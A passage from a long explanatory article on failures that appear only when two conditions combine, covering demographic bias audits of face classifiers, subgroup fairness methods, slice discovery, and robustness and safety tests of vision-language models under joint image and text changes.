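| Darker women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Error rates by skin tone alone and by gender alone already showed that these products worked badly for some people. Microsoft's system misclassified 12.9% of darker faces and 0.7% of lighter ones, and the Face++ system misclassified 21.3% of women and 0.7% of men.

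The worst error rates for skin type and gender combined were about one and a half times as high as the worst rates for either attribute alone. Microsoft's 10.7% error rate for women is an average of 20.8% for darker women and 1.7% for lighter women, so it describes neither group well. Darker women made up 21% of the people in the collection but accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's errors. The system misclassified about 56 of 271 darker women, which puts the true rate between roughly 16% and 26%, so the result is too large to be chance.

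If the separate effects of skin type and gender simply added together, Microsoft's error rate for darker women would be 6.0 + 1.7 − 0.0 = 7.7%, with lighter men as the baseline. The actual rate is 13.1 percentage points higher. This difference, called the interaction contrast, is 28.6 points for Face++ and 15.9 for IBM. The Face++ figure is less certain because its rates for lighter women and lighter men are too low to produce the 4.7% average for lighter faces in this collection. If the rate for lighter women were nearer 10%, which would fit the other figures, the contrast would be about 25 points.

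Whether a system's errors count as a joint failure depends on the error rate allowed. If a system passes on any group with an error rate below 10%, Microsoft and Face++ fail only on darker women, so both count as joint failures. IBM does not, because it also fails on darker men, who differ from the baseline in only one attribute. If the limit is 5%, all three systems fail on at least one such group, so none counts as a joint failure.

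Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether photo quality explained the result, since the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. They analyzed the 437 South African portraits separately, because these were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker people. On these portraits, Microsoft's system made no errors on men or lighter women but misclassified 23.8% of darker women.

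It is less clear that skin colour itself caused the errors. A tester can add fog to a photograph without changing anything else, but the four groups in this audit consist of different people, who may differ in more than skin colour. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go along with facial shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were scarce in the training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested how far various features influence the classification. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites a study in which Muthukumar concluded that skin type had a minimal effect on the classifiers' decisions. If that is right, "darker" in the table partly stands for something else, and adjusting the brightness of the photographs would not fix the problem.

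### Repairs and later audits

All three companies released new versions within about seven months of learning the results. Researchers repeated the audit in August 2018 and found that the gap in error rates between the best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate on every system. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women.

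The Mercury News' *Less biased facial recognition?* (2018) reports IBM's claim that it had cut its error rate nearly tenfold. On the parliamentary portraits, its overall error rate fell less than threefold, from 12.1% to about 4.4%. IBM may have measured its improvement on other photographs. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) tested Amazon's and Microsoft's classifiers and an open-source one on a different collection, and all three were least accurate on African-American women.

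Police mostly use face recognition, which compares a photograph with others to find the same person. The worst error is a false match, because it can lead police to an innocent person. NIST reported in 2019 that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. It now routinely publishes results for joint groups. Its *FRTE Demographics*, updated in March 2025, compares each algorithm's best and worst rates across 50 groups, one for each combination of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes.

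In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory tested the system that police use to search their national database of custody photographs. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that, at one of the system's lower settings, searches falsely matched 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The rate was particularly high for Black women. As in Gender Shades, comparing groups by a single attribute was enough to reveal the problem, and combining attributes showed where it was worst. The Information Commissioner's Office complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police had objected to a more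 accurate version because it produced fewer potential suspects.

According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office has since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. However, a small test could miss a large difference between groups. For example, if one group had a false match rate of 0.04% and another had five times that rate, a test with 1,000 searches per group would produce an average of only two false matches for the second group, too few to distinguish from chance.

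False matches have led to wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026. In one, police held a woman for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

### Fairness gerrymandering

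Signs of a problem were visible in the single-attribute figures in these audits, but such figures can also hide a problem completely. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical population that is half Black and half white and, independently, half men and half women. A classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else.

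| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| **White** | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| **Both** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can reject every Black woman and every white man and still have equal rejection rates when an auditor compares men with women, or Black people with white people. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

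Averages hide the problem here, but one-at-a-time testing would reveal it. The classifier accepts a white woman, but if a tester changes only the sex or only the race, it rejects the resulting person. The rate for all men doesn't show this because it combines men whom the classifier always accepts with men whom it always rejects.

Checking every pair of attributes isn't always enough either. Suppose a classifier looks at three yes/no attributes and accepts anyone with an even number of "yes" values. If the attributes are independent and evenly split, half the people in any group defined by two attributes are accepted. The disparity appears only in groups defined by all three, where the acceptance rate is either 0% or 100%.

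Such a classifier is contrived, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up study in which common methods for making classifiers fair often equalised the rates for single attributes but left substantial differences between groups defined by combinations of attributes.

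### Subgroup fairness and multicalibration

Kearns and colleagues respond with a requirement that covers a large family of groups at once. For every group in the family, a classifier must satisfy

share of the population in the group × |overall acceptance rate − group's acceptance rate| ≤ γ

where γ is a small tolerance. Black women in the example are a quarter of the population, and their acceptance rate is 50 points below the overall rate, so the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. With γ set at 0.01, the classifier fails. The same rule can apply to false positive rates instead of acceptance rates.

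The rule protects small groups less because it multiplies by the group's share of the population. If the classifier rejected everyone in a group that made up 1% of the population, the left side would be 0.005 and the classifier would pass. Kearns and colleagues include the share because rates estimated from a handful of people are unreliable.

The number of groups also makes them hard to check one by one. Twenty yes/no attributes define about a million groups if each group specifies all of them, and about 3.5 billion if a group may leave some unspecified. In the method of Kearns and colleagues, the auditor instead trains a second model to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If this model is more accurate than always guessing the more common decision, its rule identifies a group that the classifier treats differently. In the example, guessing is right half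 the time, while the rule "Black man or white woman" is right every time.

Under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can solve this prediction task quickly in every case, even for groups as simple as "Black and female and over 60". Ordinary learning methods often find violations, but an audit that finds none doesn't prove that none exist. To train a fair classifier, Kearns and colleagues alternate between fitting the classifier and searching for the group it treats worst. The next round of fitting then penalises unfair treatment of that group. On a dataset about crime in American communities with 18 protected attributes, they approximately equalised false positive rates across a very large family of groups and still got useful predictions.

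*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes a different requirement, multicalibration, for models that predict probabilities. A model is calibrated for a group if, for example, about 30% of the members it gives a 30% chance of repaying a loan do repay. A calibrated model can still be unfair to some members of the group. Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 800 have a 20% chance. A model that gives everyone the average, 34%, is perfectly calibrated for the group, but a lender using it could deny loans to the 200 who would probably repay. Multicalibration requires the model to be calibrated, within a tolerance, for every sufficiently large group in a chosen family. If the family includes a group that picks out the 200, the model that gives everyone 34% fails the requirement.

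To achieve this, a program starts with any set of predictions, searches for a group and a predicted value where the predictions are off, shifts those predictions towards the true rate, and repeats until it finds no more violations. In general, the running time grows in proportion to the number of groups, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that large savings are impossible without helpful structure in the groups or the data. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it grows quickly as the groups get smaller or the tolerance gets tighter. By the paper's formula, reducing the smallest protected group from 10% of the population to 1% takes about 32 times as many examples, and halving the tolerance takes about 45 times as many.

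The two requirements can conflict. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are accurate. But on the dry days, the forecast chance of rain was still 80% in the first city and 20% in the second, and a rule that equalised such errors would make the forecasts worse. Multicalibration does not require equal errors, so it reduces accuracy by almost nothing. It also does not correct any injustice in the data. If past discrimination has lowered a group's incomes, a multicalibrated model will accurately predict fewer repayments. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that a lender or a government may then want to favour the group deliberately.

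### Searching for groups nobody listed

Both requirements need someone to choose the attributes in advance. Slice discovery looks for failing groups without such a list. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a subgroup whose average error exceeds the overall average by a set amount, and whose members have enough in common for a person to interpret it. One method, Domino, works on images in four steps:

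1. Run the model on labelled images that it did not train on. A large model makes few errors on its own training images, so they reveal little.
2. Convert each image to an embedding, a list of numbers, using a model such as CLIP that also converts text. Similar images get similar embeddings, and so do images and the phrases that describe them.
3. Sort the images into clusters by their embeddings, their correct answers and the model's predictions, so that images in a cluster both look alike and tend to produce the same errors.
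4. Compare each cluster's embedding with those of a large stock of phrases, and report the closest phrase as its description.

*CASPER* (2026) reports that Domino's developers applied it to natural images, medical images and time series. For a gender classifier, Domino might return a cluster labelled "women with very short hair". But the label is only the closest phrase available, and *GH-ESD* (2025) argues that clusters found this way often don't match any concept a person would recognise. A developer can check the label by collecting new photographs that fit it and measuring the classifier's error rate on them.

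It is hard to tell how often the reported slices are real. Researchers usually test a method on data where they already know the failing groups. *CB-SLICE* (2026) takes the ten images that most clearly belong to a reported slice and measures the share that come from a known one. But the measure uses only the best-fitting reported slice for each known slice, so reporting extra, spurious slices does not lower a method's score. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that ordinary datasets have no list of true slices to compare with, and that the field has no standard evaluation. It also warns against counting each slice as a separate fault, because improving a model on one slice raised performance on other slices that shared one of its attributes.

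### Small samples and false alarms

If two independent attributes each occur in 1% of people, one person in 10,000 has both. A random sample of 10,000 people will contain one such person on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. Getting 30 would take a sample of about 300,000.

Even 30 is a small test, as it was for the towed vehicles. If a system's true error rate for the group is p, the chance that it makes no errors on 30 people is

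(1 − p)^30

This is 5% when p is about 9.5%, so a perfect score can't rule out error rates below that. The South African portraits in Gender Shades included about 27 lighter women, and all three systems classified every one correctly. IBM's system misclassified 7.1% of lighter women in the full collection, and a system with that error rate would classify all 27 correctly about one time in seven.

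Researchers can avoid needing a huge random sample by looking for members of the group, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they chose their parliaments. But they have to know which group to look for, and a search that tries many groups produces false alarms. Kearns and colleagues point out that if an auditor may define a group after seeing the classifier's errors, every imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified.

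Suppose a classifier has the same 10% error rate for everyone, and an auditor examines 1,000 subgroups of 20 people each. By chance, about 11 of these subgroups will have six or more errors, a rate of at least 30%. An auditor who reported only those 11 would wrongly suggest that the classifier is less accurate for those groups.

The standard correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, a 5% risk becomes 0.005% per test, and a subgroup of 20 needs ten errors before the auditor reports it. This prevents nearly all false alarms, but it also excludes most real findings. A subgroup whose true error rate was 30%, three times the average, would reach ten errors only about 5% of the time.

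Retesting on new people usually works better. If the auditor tests 20 new people from each of the 11 suspicious subgroups, chance alone would cause at least one subgroup to reach six errors again in only about one audit in eight. A subgroup with a true error rate of 30% would reach six errors more than half the time. The auditor must find the new people separately, though, and for a combination that occurs once in 10,000 people, this may be the most expensive part of the audit.

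## Vision-language models given a degraded image and a degraded question

To test vision-language models, researchers can use a program to blur a photograph, misspell a question, or do both, while leaving everything else unchanged. They can therefore create rare combinations and matched controls easily, whereas an auditor who needs people with a rare combination of attributes has to find them. Researchers have run large experiments of this kind.

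*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) starts with an engineer whose visual assistant has passed separate tests on blurred photographs and mistyped questions. Some users will send both together, so the engineer needs to know which of the questions that passed could still fail.

### Four hundred joint tests per question

Wan and Wang took 1,500 questions about photographs from three public collections. They damaged each photograph in five ways (blur, noise, JPEG compression, changed brightness and changed contrast) and each question in five ways (typos, neighbouring-key errors, characters that a text scanner might confuse, faulty spacing or punctuation, and random capitals). They applied each kind of damage at four strengths, producing 20 damaged versions of each photograph and 20 of each question. Each model answered 441 versions of every photograph-question pair: the original, 40 with only the photograph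 or only the question damaged, and 400 with both damaged.

The models were BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. Anyone can download them, and they are small by current standards, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters each. Together they gave about 2.6 million answers.

A misspelling must not change a question's meaning, so the program that made typing, key and scanner errors did not alter digits, negations, question words or words of fewer than four letters. Two people then read 300 damaged questions and judged that all of them kept their meaning.

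For one photograph, the correct answer to the question was "Black". Qwen2.5-VL gave that answer when the photograph had the mildest blur, and again when the question had scanner errors of the second strength, which replace letters with similar characters, such as "o" with "0". It gave a different answer when both changes were present:

| | Original question | Question with scanner errors |
|---|---|---|
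| **Original photograph** | Black | Black |
| **Slightly blurred photograph** | Black | Brown |

The model answered this question correctly in all 40 single tests and failed only four of its 400 joint tests, all of which combined blur with scanner errors. BLIP-2 made a similar mistake after even milder changes. When the photograph was lightly compressed and "side" was misspelled as "sode", it answered that a mouse pad was in the middle instead of on the left, although it had answered correctly with either change alone.

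### Few failed tests, many affected questions

Wan and Wang looked for joint failures only among questions that a model had answered correctly in the original version and in all 40 single tests. The table shows how many questions met this condition and the results of their joint tests.

| Model | Questions passing every single test | Joint tests failed | Questions failing at least one joint test |
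|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 1.05% | 61% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 0.30% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 0.51% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 0.42% | 26% |

For the Qwen models, under 0.6% of joint tests failed, but more than a quarter of the questions had at least one failure because each question was tested 400 times. Qwen2.5-VL's 540 questions went through 216,000 joint tests, of which 1,111 failed. Those failures fell on 155 questions (29%), an average of about seven each.

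The failures were concentrated in a minority of questions, with Qwen2.5-VL failing two or more joint tests on 22% of its questions and exactly one on only 7%. The same number of failures spread at random would have affected about 87% of the questions. A likely reason for the concentration is that the model favored the correct answer by only a small margin on some questions, so many different combinations were enough to change its answer.

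Someone who sends one of these questions once, with a random combination of damage from the set, has about a 0.5% chance of getting a wrong answer. The 29% is more relevant to a developer who wants an answer to stay correct under all the listed conditions. That figure also depends on how many conditions the developer lists. With three kinds of damage to the image and three to the question, instead of five each, there are 144 joint tests, and the share of affected questions falls to about 16% for Qwen2.5-VL and 15% for Qwen3-VL.

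Single tests still revealed failures on more questions than joint tests did. Qwen2.5-VL answered about 1,072 of the original questions correctly, but it failed at least one single test on roughly half of those. An engineer who ran only the joint tests would find many failures without knowing which ones required both changes.

Average accuracy hides most of these joint failures. Qwen2.5-VL was right on 69.4% of all single tests and 67.3% of all joint tests. Averages can also rank models differently than a test of joint failures does. Qwen2.5-VL had slightly higher joint accuracy than LLaVA-1.5, but it failed slightly more often on the combinations whose original and single versions every model had answered correctly.

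### Passing the strongest combinations

An engineer who can't run all 400 joint tests might run only the 25 that pair one of five kinds of image damage with one of five kinds of question damage, both at full strength. These tests exposed 92 of Qwen2.5-VL's 155 affected questions. Of the 448 questions that passed all 25, 63, or 14%, failed a different joint test. For Qwen3-VL the figure was 11%. The question about the black object was among those that passed all 25. Testing every combination in which the two strengths were equal took 100 tests, and 8% of the questions that passed them for Qwen2.5-VL and 7% for Qwen3-VL still failed another joint test.

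A model can answer correctly under strong damage and fail under weaker damage of the same kind, partly because Wan and Wang generated each strength separately. A strongly damaged question has more errors, but they can fall in different places, so a word that the weaker version misspells may be intact in the stronger one. Brightness might go up at one strength and down at another. The strongest test therefore doesn't include the milder ones. For Qwen2.5-VL, full-strength image damage with text damage one level lower exposed more than half of the failures that the strongest tests had missed.

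Other experiments also suggest that more damage doesn't always do more harm. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models and found that mild damage to an image can raise accuracy while making the models' confidence less reliable. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems that accept text, images and sound, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the images were very noisy, all 14 were less accurate with mildly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. One possible reason is that a model relies on text that looks nearly intact and ignores text that is obviously broken, but the experiment did not identify the cause.

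### Could noise or bad grading explain the failures?

The failure rate was near 0.5%, so slight random variation could in principle produce every joint failure. The models always chose the most probable next word, so a repeated test should give the same answer, but small differences in how a computer groups its calculations can occasionally change it. Wan and Wang therefore reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models, along with an equal number of joint tests that the models had passed on the same questions.

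About 90% of the failures occurred again in the rerun, while only 0.3% of the tests that had passed now failed for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.6% for Qwen3-VL. If the original failures had been random, the rerun would have reproduced very few of them. In about 85% of cases, the joint test failed again and the original and both single versions were still correct. At least one failure remained for 151 of the 155 affected questions with Qwen2.5-VL and 161 of 170 with Qwen3-VL.

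Grading is a more serious concern. A program accepted answers that exactly matched a reference answer, and a small language model judged the rest. That judge belongs to the Qwen series, like two of the models it graded. It also marked answers wrong for breaking the instruction to be short, but dropping this requirement barely changed the results.

Wan and Wang themselves reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only one joint test, so a single grading error would have changed the question's status. They upheld 57 (80%). In four others, the judge should have accepted the model's answer, and the remaining ten involved disputed answers or problems with the input. Qwen2.5-VL had 37 questions with only one failed joint test, and removing a fifth of them would lower its share of affected questions from 29% to about 27%. Independent reviewers would have made this check more convincing,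 but the error rate would have to be far higher to explain most of the failures.

### When two harmless edits change the right answer

Two edits that each preserve the right answer can change it when combined. Misspellings rarely do this, but rewording a sentence or changing the colours in a picture can. Suppose a picture shows a bright red umbrella, and a model has to decide whether the statement "The umbrella is red" is true. The right answer is still "true" if a tester only darkens the umbrella to a deep red, or only changes the statement to "The umbrella is bright red". If the tester makes both edits, the right answer becomes "false", so a model that switches from "true" to "false" is correct.

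Duan and colleagues designed VLTest to separate such cases from real failures. For every joint test, they also run the three matched controls, and they call these four inputs cells. They count a joint failure only if the right answer is the same in all four cells.

The cells must also differ only in the edits. VLTest edits a picture by converting it into a grid of codes, replacing some of the most common codes, and converting the grid back. The conversion alone can alter small details, and it changed a model's answer for 4% to 9% of the pictures used. Duan and colleagues therefore put every picture through the conversion, including the ones they did not edit. Otherwise, the conversion would have affected the pictures in the joint test but not those in the text-only control.

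A separate vision-language model, Llama 4 Maverick, judges the results. It receives the original input with its known answer and first determines whether the edited input should have the same answer, without access to the tested model's output. It then evaluates that output. When people checked samples of the joint failures reported by VLTest's main version, they agreed with about 90% to 95% of them, depending on the task.

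In experiments on matching captions to pictures, checking statements about pairs of pictures, and answering questions, VLTest's main version produced 110,152 apparent joint failures. The checks rejected 22.5% of them:

| Result of the checks | Share of apparent joint failures |
|---|---|
| Rejected after checking the joint input | 19.7% |
| Rejected after checking the single-edit inputs | 2.8% |
| Confirmed as joint failures | 77.5% |

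In 8.3% of the apparent failures, the two edits together changed which answer was correct, although neither did so alone, as in the umbrella example. Checking the edited picture and the edited text separately can't reveal this, so the judge has to examine them together.

The 2.8% understates how much the single-edit controls matter, because VLTest had already run every single-edit test and used the results to choose which edits to combine. In the main version, it paired only edits that had each, on its own, still left the model giving an accepted answer, so most of the filtering happened before the joint tests began. Some of the 2.8% also came from contradictory judgments, in which the judge accepted that the right answer was unchanged and then marked that same answer wrong.

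In one confirmed failure, the tester slightly changed the shading in a picture of donuts and reworded "What color are the donuts?" as "Which color do these donuts have?" The model answered "brown" with neither edit and with either one alone, but "yellow" with both. In another, a model stopped recognising that a caption about two women playing tennis matched its picture after the tester altered the court's shade and texture and changed "women" to "females".

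VLTest's main version found 91 to 197 confirmed joint failures per 1,000 joint tests on the models built for these tasks, while M3-Test found 3 to 10. The rates measure different things. VLTest used edits that change wording and visual content, and it required the model to pass only the two single tests that matched each combination. M3-Test used simpler damage and excluded every question that had failed any of its 40 single tests, which removed many of the most fragile questions.

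### Most joint failures are additive

M3-Test records only whether an answer is right, so it can't separate additive failures from interaction failures. Some of the models in VLTest also report a score for each answer, so Duan and colleagues could calculate margins for 84,768 joint failures. Only 16.5% were interaction failures (about 14% to 23% across the models and tasks), and the rest were additive.

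Together, the two edits also tended to lower the margin slightly less than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model's margin is 1.0 on the original, 0.3 with the edited picture and 0.2 with the edited text. Adding the two drops predicts a margin of −0.5. If the actual margin is −0.38, the answer is still wrong, but the interaction contrast is +0.12, close to the median that Duan and colleagues measured. A typical joint failure in these models therefore resembles the overloaded kitchen circuit, except that the total load is slightly less than the sum.

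This helps explain why M3-Test's failures cluster on particular questions. If a model's margin on a question is narrow, many pairs of small losses will push it below zero.

In principle, a tester could predict additive failures from the margins in the single tests, but this would be difficult in practice. When the only possible answers are "true" and "false", there is just one wrong answer to compare with the right one. A model that writes its own answer could give many wrong answers, and Duan and colleagues measured its margin against the one it gave in the joint test. A tester who hasn't run that test doesn't know which wrong answer to use. The 16.5% also describes only combinations that failed. Because the effects often partly cancel, there may be many other combinations for which adding the effects predicts a failure that doesn't happen.

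If effects mostly add, two small changes should be able to have the same effect as one large change. Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026), in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, found this in some cases. They asked four models to draw boxes around named objects, then used a program to search for damage to the inputs that would spoil the boxes. The program could damage the picture, the text, or both, up to a fixed total. In several set-ups, changing both inputs caused at least as many failures as changing only one, with smaller changes to each input.

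A search that rewards failures can also drift towards inputs that nobody could use. Weissl and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewarding small changes too, and then asked people to attempt the task. People judged 60% to 76% of the inputs understandable enough, depending on the model, and located the objects more accurately than the models did. Unreadable inputs therefore don't explain all the failures, but a sizeable minority of the tests may have been unfair.

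### Predicting larger combinations

Adding a third or fourth kind of damage makes exhaustive testing much more expensive. TestifAI, the software by Arif and colleagues, avoids most of that expense by predicting the larger combinations. The simplest prediction assumes that disturbances act independently, so their success rates multiply. If the earlier example of 90% and 80% gains a third disturbance with a rate of 70%, the model should be right on

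0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

or about 50% of inputs under all three. A tester can check the assumption on pairs first. If the measured result for each pair is close to the product of its two single results, multiplying all three is reasonable.

When the assumption fails, TestifAI uses a random forest, which is a collection of simple decision trees that each sort cases by questions such as "is the blur above level 2?" Its procedure has four steps:

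1. The tester chooses the disturbances and divides each into levels of strength.
2. TestifAI runs the model without disturbances, with each one alone, and with every pair.
3. It trains the random forest to predict from the strengths alone whether the model will answer correctly.
4. It uses the forest to estimate the model's accuracy for combinations it has not run.

In the earlier example of three disturbances and 216 tests, TestifAI runs 91 tests and predicts the other 125, which saves 58% of the model runs. It also stops a test early once the running estimate of accuracy settles, bringing the total saving to between 60% and 80%.

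Arif and colleagues checked the predictions by running all the tests on tasks such as reading handwritten digits and recognising traffic signs. The overall error stayed below 7%, but it was larger for some groups of tests, reaching 10.9 percentage points when all three disturbances were at level 3 or above. TestifAI had run none of the tests in that group, which covers the conditions where an engineer would most expect trouble. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the method may misjudge a model when three disturbances together have an effect that no pair reveals, and they suggest running a few three-way tests if a tester suspects this.

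### Can an accurate average find the failing request?

An accurate estimate of a model's average performance doesn't show which requests will fail. Wan and Wang illustrate this with four requests, shown here for two imaginary models that give identical results in the single tests.

| Request | Image change alone | Text change alone | Both, model X | Both, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | wrong |
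| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Each model answers half the requests correctly in every column. But model Y fails on request 1, the only request that passed both single tests, so it has a joint failure and model X has none. A predicted accuracy of 50% would be exactly right for both models, so it would not distinguish them.

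TestifAI's random forest can't do so either, because it receives only the strengths of the disturbances and therefore makes the same prediction for every photograph at a given combination of strengths. Joint failures can also be too rare to affect an average noticeably. Among the Qwen2.5-VL questions that passed every test with a single disturbance, only 0.51% of joint tests failed, but those failures affected 29% of the questions. An estimate of the pass rate could miss all of them and be wrong by only one percentage point, much less than TestifAI's largest errors.

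The predictions are more useful for deciding what to test. If TestifAI estimates that accuracy drops sharply when blur and low contrast occur together, a developer can test that combination more thoroughly. The developer still has to run the model on individual photographs to find the ones that fail.

### Which combinations to try first

Wan and Wang had the results of all 400 joint tests, so they could calculate how many affected questions a tester would have found by running only some of the tests. They compared several orders for choosing the first 25, skipping any test whose damage produced an input already tried.

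| How the tester chooses 25 joint tests | Affected Qwen2.5-VL questions found | Affected Qwen3-VL questions found |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
| Failure history of the other three models | 80% | 80% |
| Failure history of the same model | 81% | 81% |

In the covering arrays, each joint test combined four features: the kind of image damage, its strength, the kind of text damage and its strength. An array of 25 tests can include every pair of values of these features. But the black-to-brown failure requires blur at strength 1 together with scanner errors at strength 2, which specifies all four values. Including every combination of four values would take all 400 tests.

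Both the array and the strongest-first order start with 25 tests that pair each kind of image damage with each kind of text damage once. The strongest-first order uses full strength in all of these tests, whereas the array has to spread its tests across all four strengths, and in these models stronger damage caused failures more often. Wan and Wang tried 64 different arrays, and even the best one found fewer affected questions than the strongest-first order did, for every model. An array can still do better on an individual question. The full-strength tests all missed the black-to-brown failure, but an array would catch it about a quarter of the time, because four of the 16 tests that combine blur with scanner errors fail.

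The history-based order ranks the 400 combinations by how often each made other models fail, and the tester tries the worst ones first. Wan and Wang counted those failures on different photographs from the ones they used to compare the orders, so the ranking was not fitted to the test photographs. The history-based order has the greatest advantage when the tester can run very few tests. After ten tests, it had found about 70% of the affected Qwen questions, while the strongest-first order had found about 30%. By 200 tests, the two were nearly equal.

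Some of this success may depend on how similar the models are. For each Qwen model, the other three models include the second Qwen model, which may share some of its weaknesses. The gain over the strongest-first order was about 13 to 15 points for the Qwen models and 11 for LLaVA-1.5. For BLIP-2 it was only 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance with 89 affected questions.

Collecting the history also takes many model runs. Running all the single tests and 25 joint tests on each of about 300 new questions takes 10,000 to 13,000 runs in total. Building a history from three other models takes another 327,000 to 420,000. The method therefore makes sense mainly for a developer who already has complete results from earlier models.

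Those earlier results can't replace testing the new model. Qwen2.5-VL passed all 441 versions of each of 385 questions. Qwen3-VL is more accurate overall, yet it failed at least one version of 78 of them. It failed 10 of these in their original version, another 32 when only the image or only the question was degraded, and the remaining 36 only when both were degraded.

### Larger models and real photographs

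The models in M3-Test are much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and some evidence suggests that larger models do better. Duan and colleagues found 20% to 29% fewer joint failures per test in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL than in the 8-billion-parameter version. They tested each version only on inputs whose originals it had answered correctly, so the comparison isn't exact. They also found joint failures in about 12% to 19% of joint tests on two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those experiments used only 38 to 45 original inputs per task, and both models are now old.

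Kang and colleagues included newer and more capable systems in their tests. They found that the effects of damage to text, images and sound did not simply add up, and that damage to text and images together was the most consistent shared weakness. But they measured average accuracy on 273 examples, so their main results don't show how many questions a model answered correctly under each kind of damage alone but incorrectly under a combination. The M3-Test percentages may be quite different for the largest models.

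All of these studies use artificial damage. M3-Test gives every combination equal weight, although some must be much more common than others in practice. Real damage to the image and the question can also share a cause, as the Bolt's defects may have. For example, someone walking down a street may blur the photograph and mistype the question. To estimate how often users would meet these failures, researchers would need photographs and questions that people had actually sent. The studies are also very recent, and the main ones are preprints, except for TestifAI, which appeared at a software engineering conference.

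## Harmless pictures and harmless words with a harmful joint meaning

Duan and colleagues threw out joint tests in which two edits together changed the right answer, as in the umbrella example. Other researchers study such combinations deliberately, because a picture and a sentence that are each acceptable can be hateful or dangerous together. Blurring photographs and misspelling questions left the right answer unchanged in the earlier tests, but combining the picture and sentence changes it in these, so a model that still treats the pair as harmless fails.

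### When the right answer depends on the pair

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, give the example of a photographed dish and a request about it:

| | Fresh dish | Spoiled dish |
|---|---|---|
| **"Describe this dish"** | harmless | harmless |
| **"How should I serve this?"** | harmless | harmful |

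A filter that checks only the photograph must either block a harmless description of the spoiled dish or allow advice on serving it, and a filter that checks only the request can't distinguish between the two dishes.

A model could still get all four cases right by simple addition. It could give one point for a spoiled dish and one for a request to serve it, then flag any combination that scores two points. This method doesn't depend on how the picture and the words relate.

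Addition isn't always enough. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, point out that "love the way you smell today" is mean over a picture of a skunk, and "look how many people love you" is mean over a tumbleweed. If the pictures change places, both memes are merely odd:

| | Skunk | Tumbleweed |
|---|---|---|
| **"Love the way you smell today"** | mean | odd |
| **"Look how many people love you"** | odd | mean |

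Adding separate scores for the picture and the sentence can't separate the two mean memes from the two odd ones. The mean memes together contain both pictures and both sentences, and so do the odd ones, so the two pairs have the same total score. If both mean memes score above the threshold, at least one odd meme must as well. To classify all four correctly, a model has to interpret each sentence together with its picture.

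### The Hateful Memes challenge

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built a collection of 10,000 memes to test this ability. They narrowed more than a million images from public social media groups to about 46,000 candidate memes, leaving out any with slurs, since a slur is hateful whatever the picture. Annotators rebuilt memes using licensed stock photographs, and others rated how hateful the results were.

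For each hateful meme, the annotators then looked for two minimal changes that would each make it harmless, one to the picture and one to the text. Replacing the skunk with roses makes "love the way you smell today" a compliment. Keeping the skunk but changing the text to "skunks have a very particular smell" makes the meme a plain statement. The researchers called these altered versions benign confounders. A model that has learned to flag the original sentence will wrongly flag the meme with roses, and one that has learned to flag skunks will wrongly flag the plain statement.

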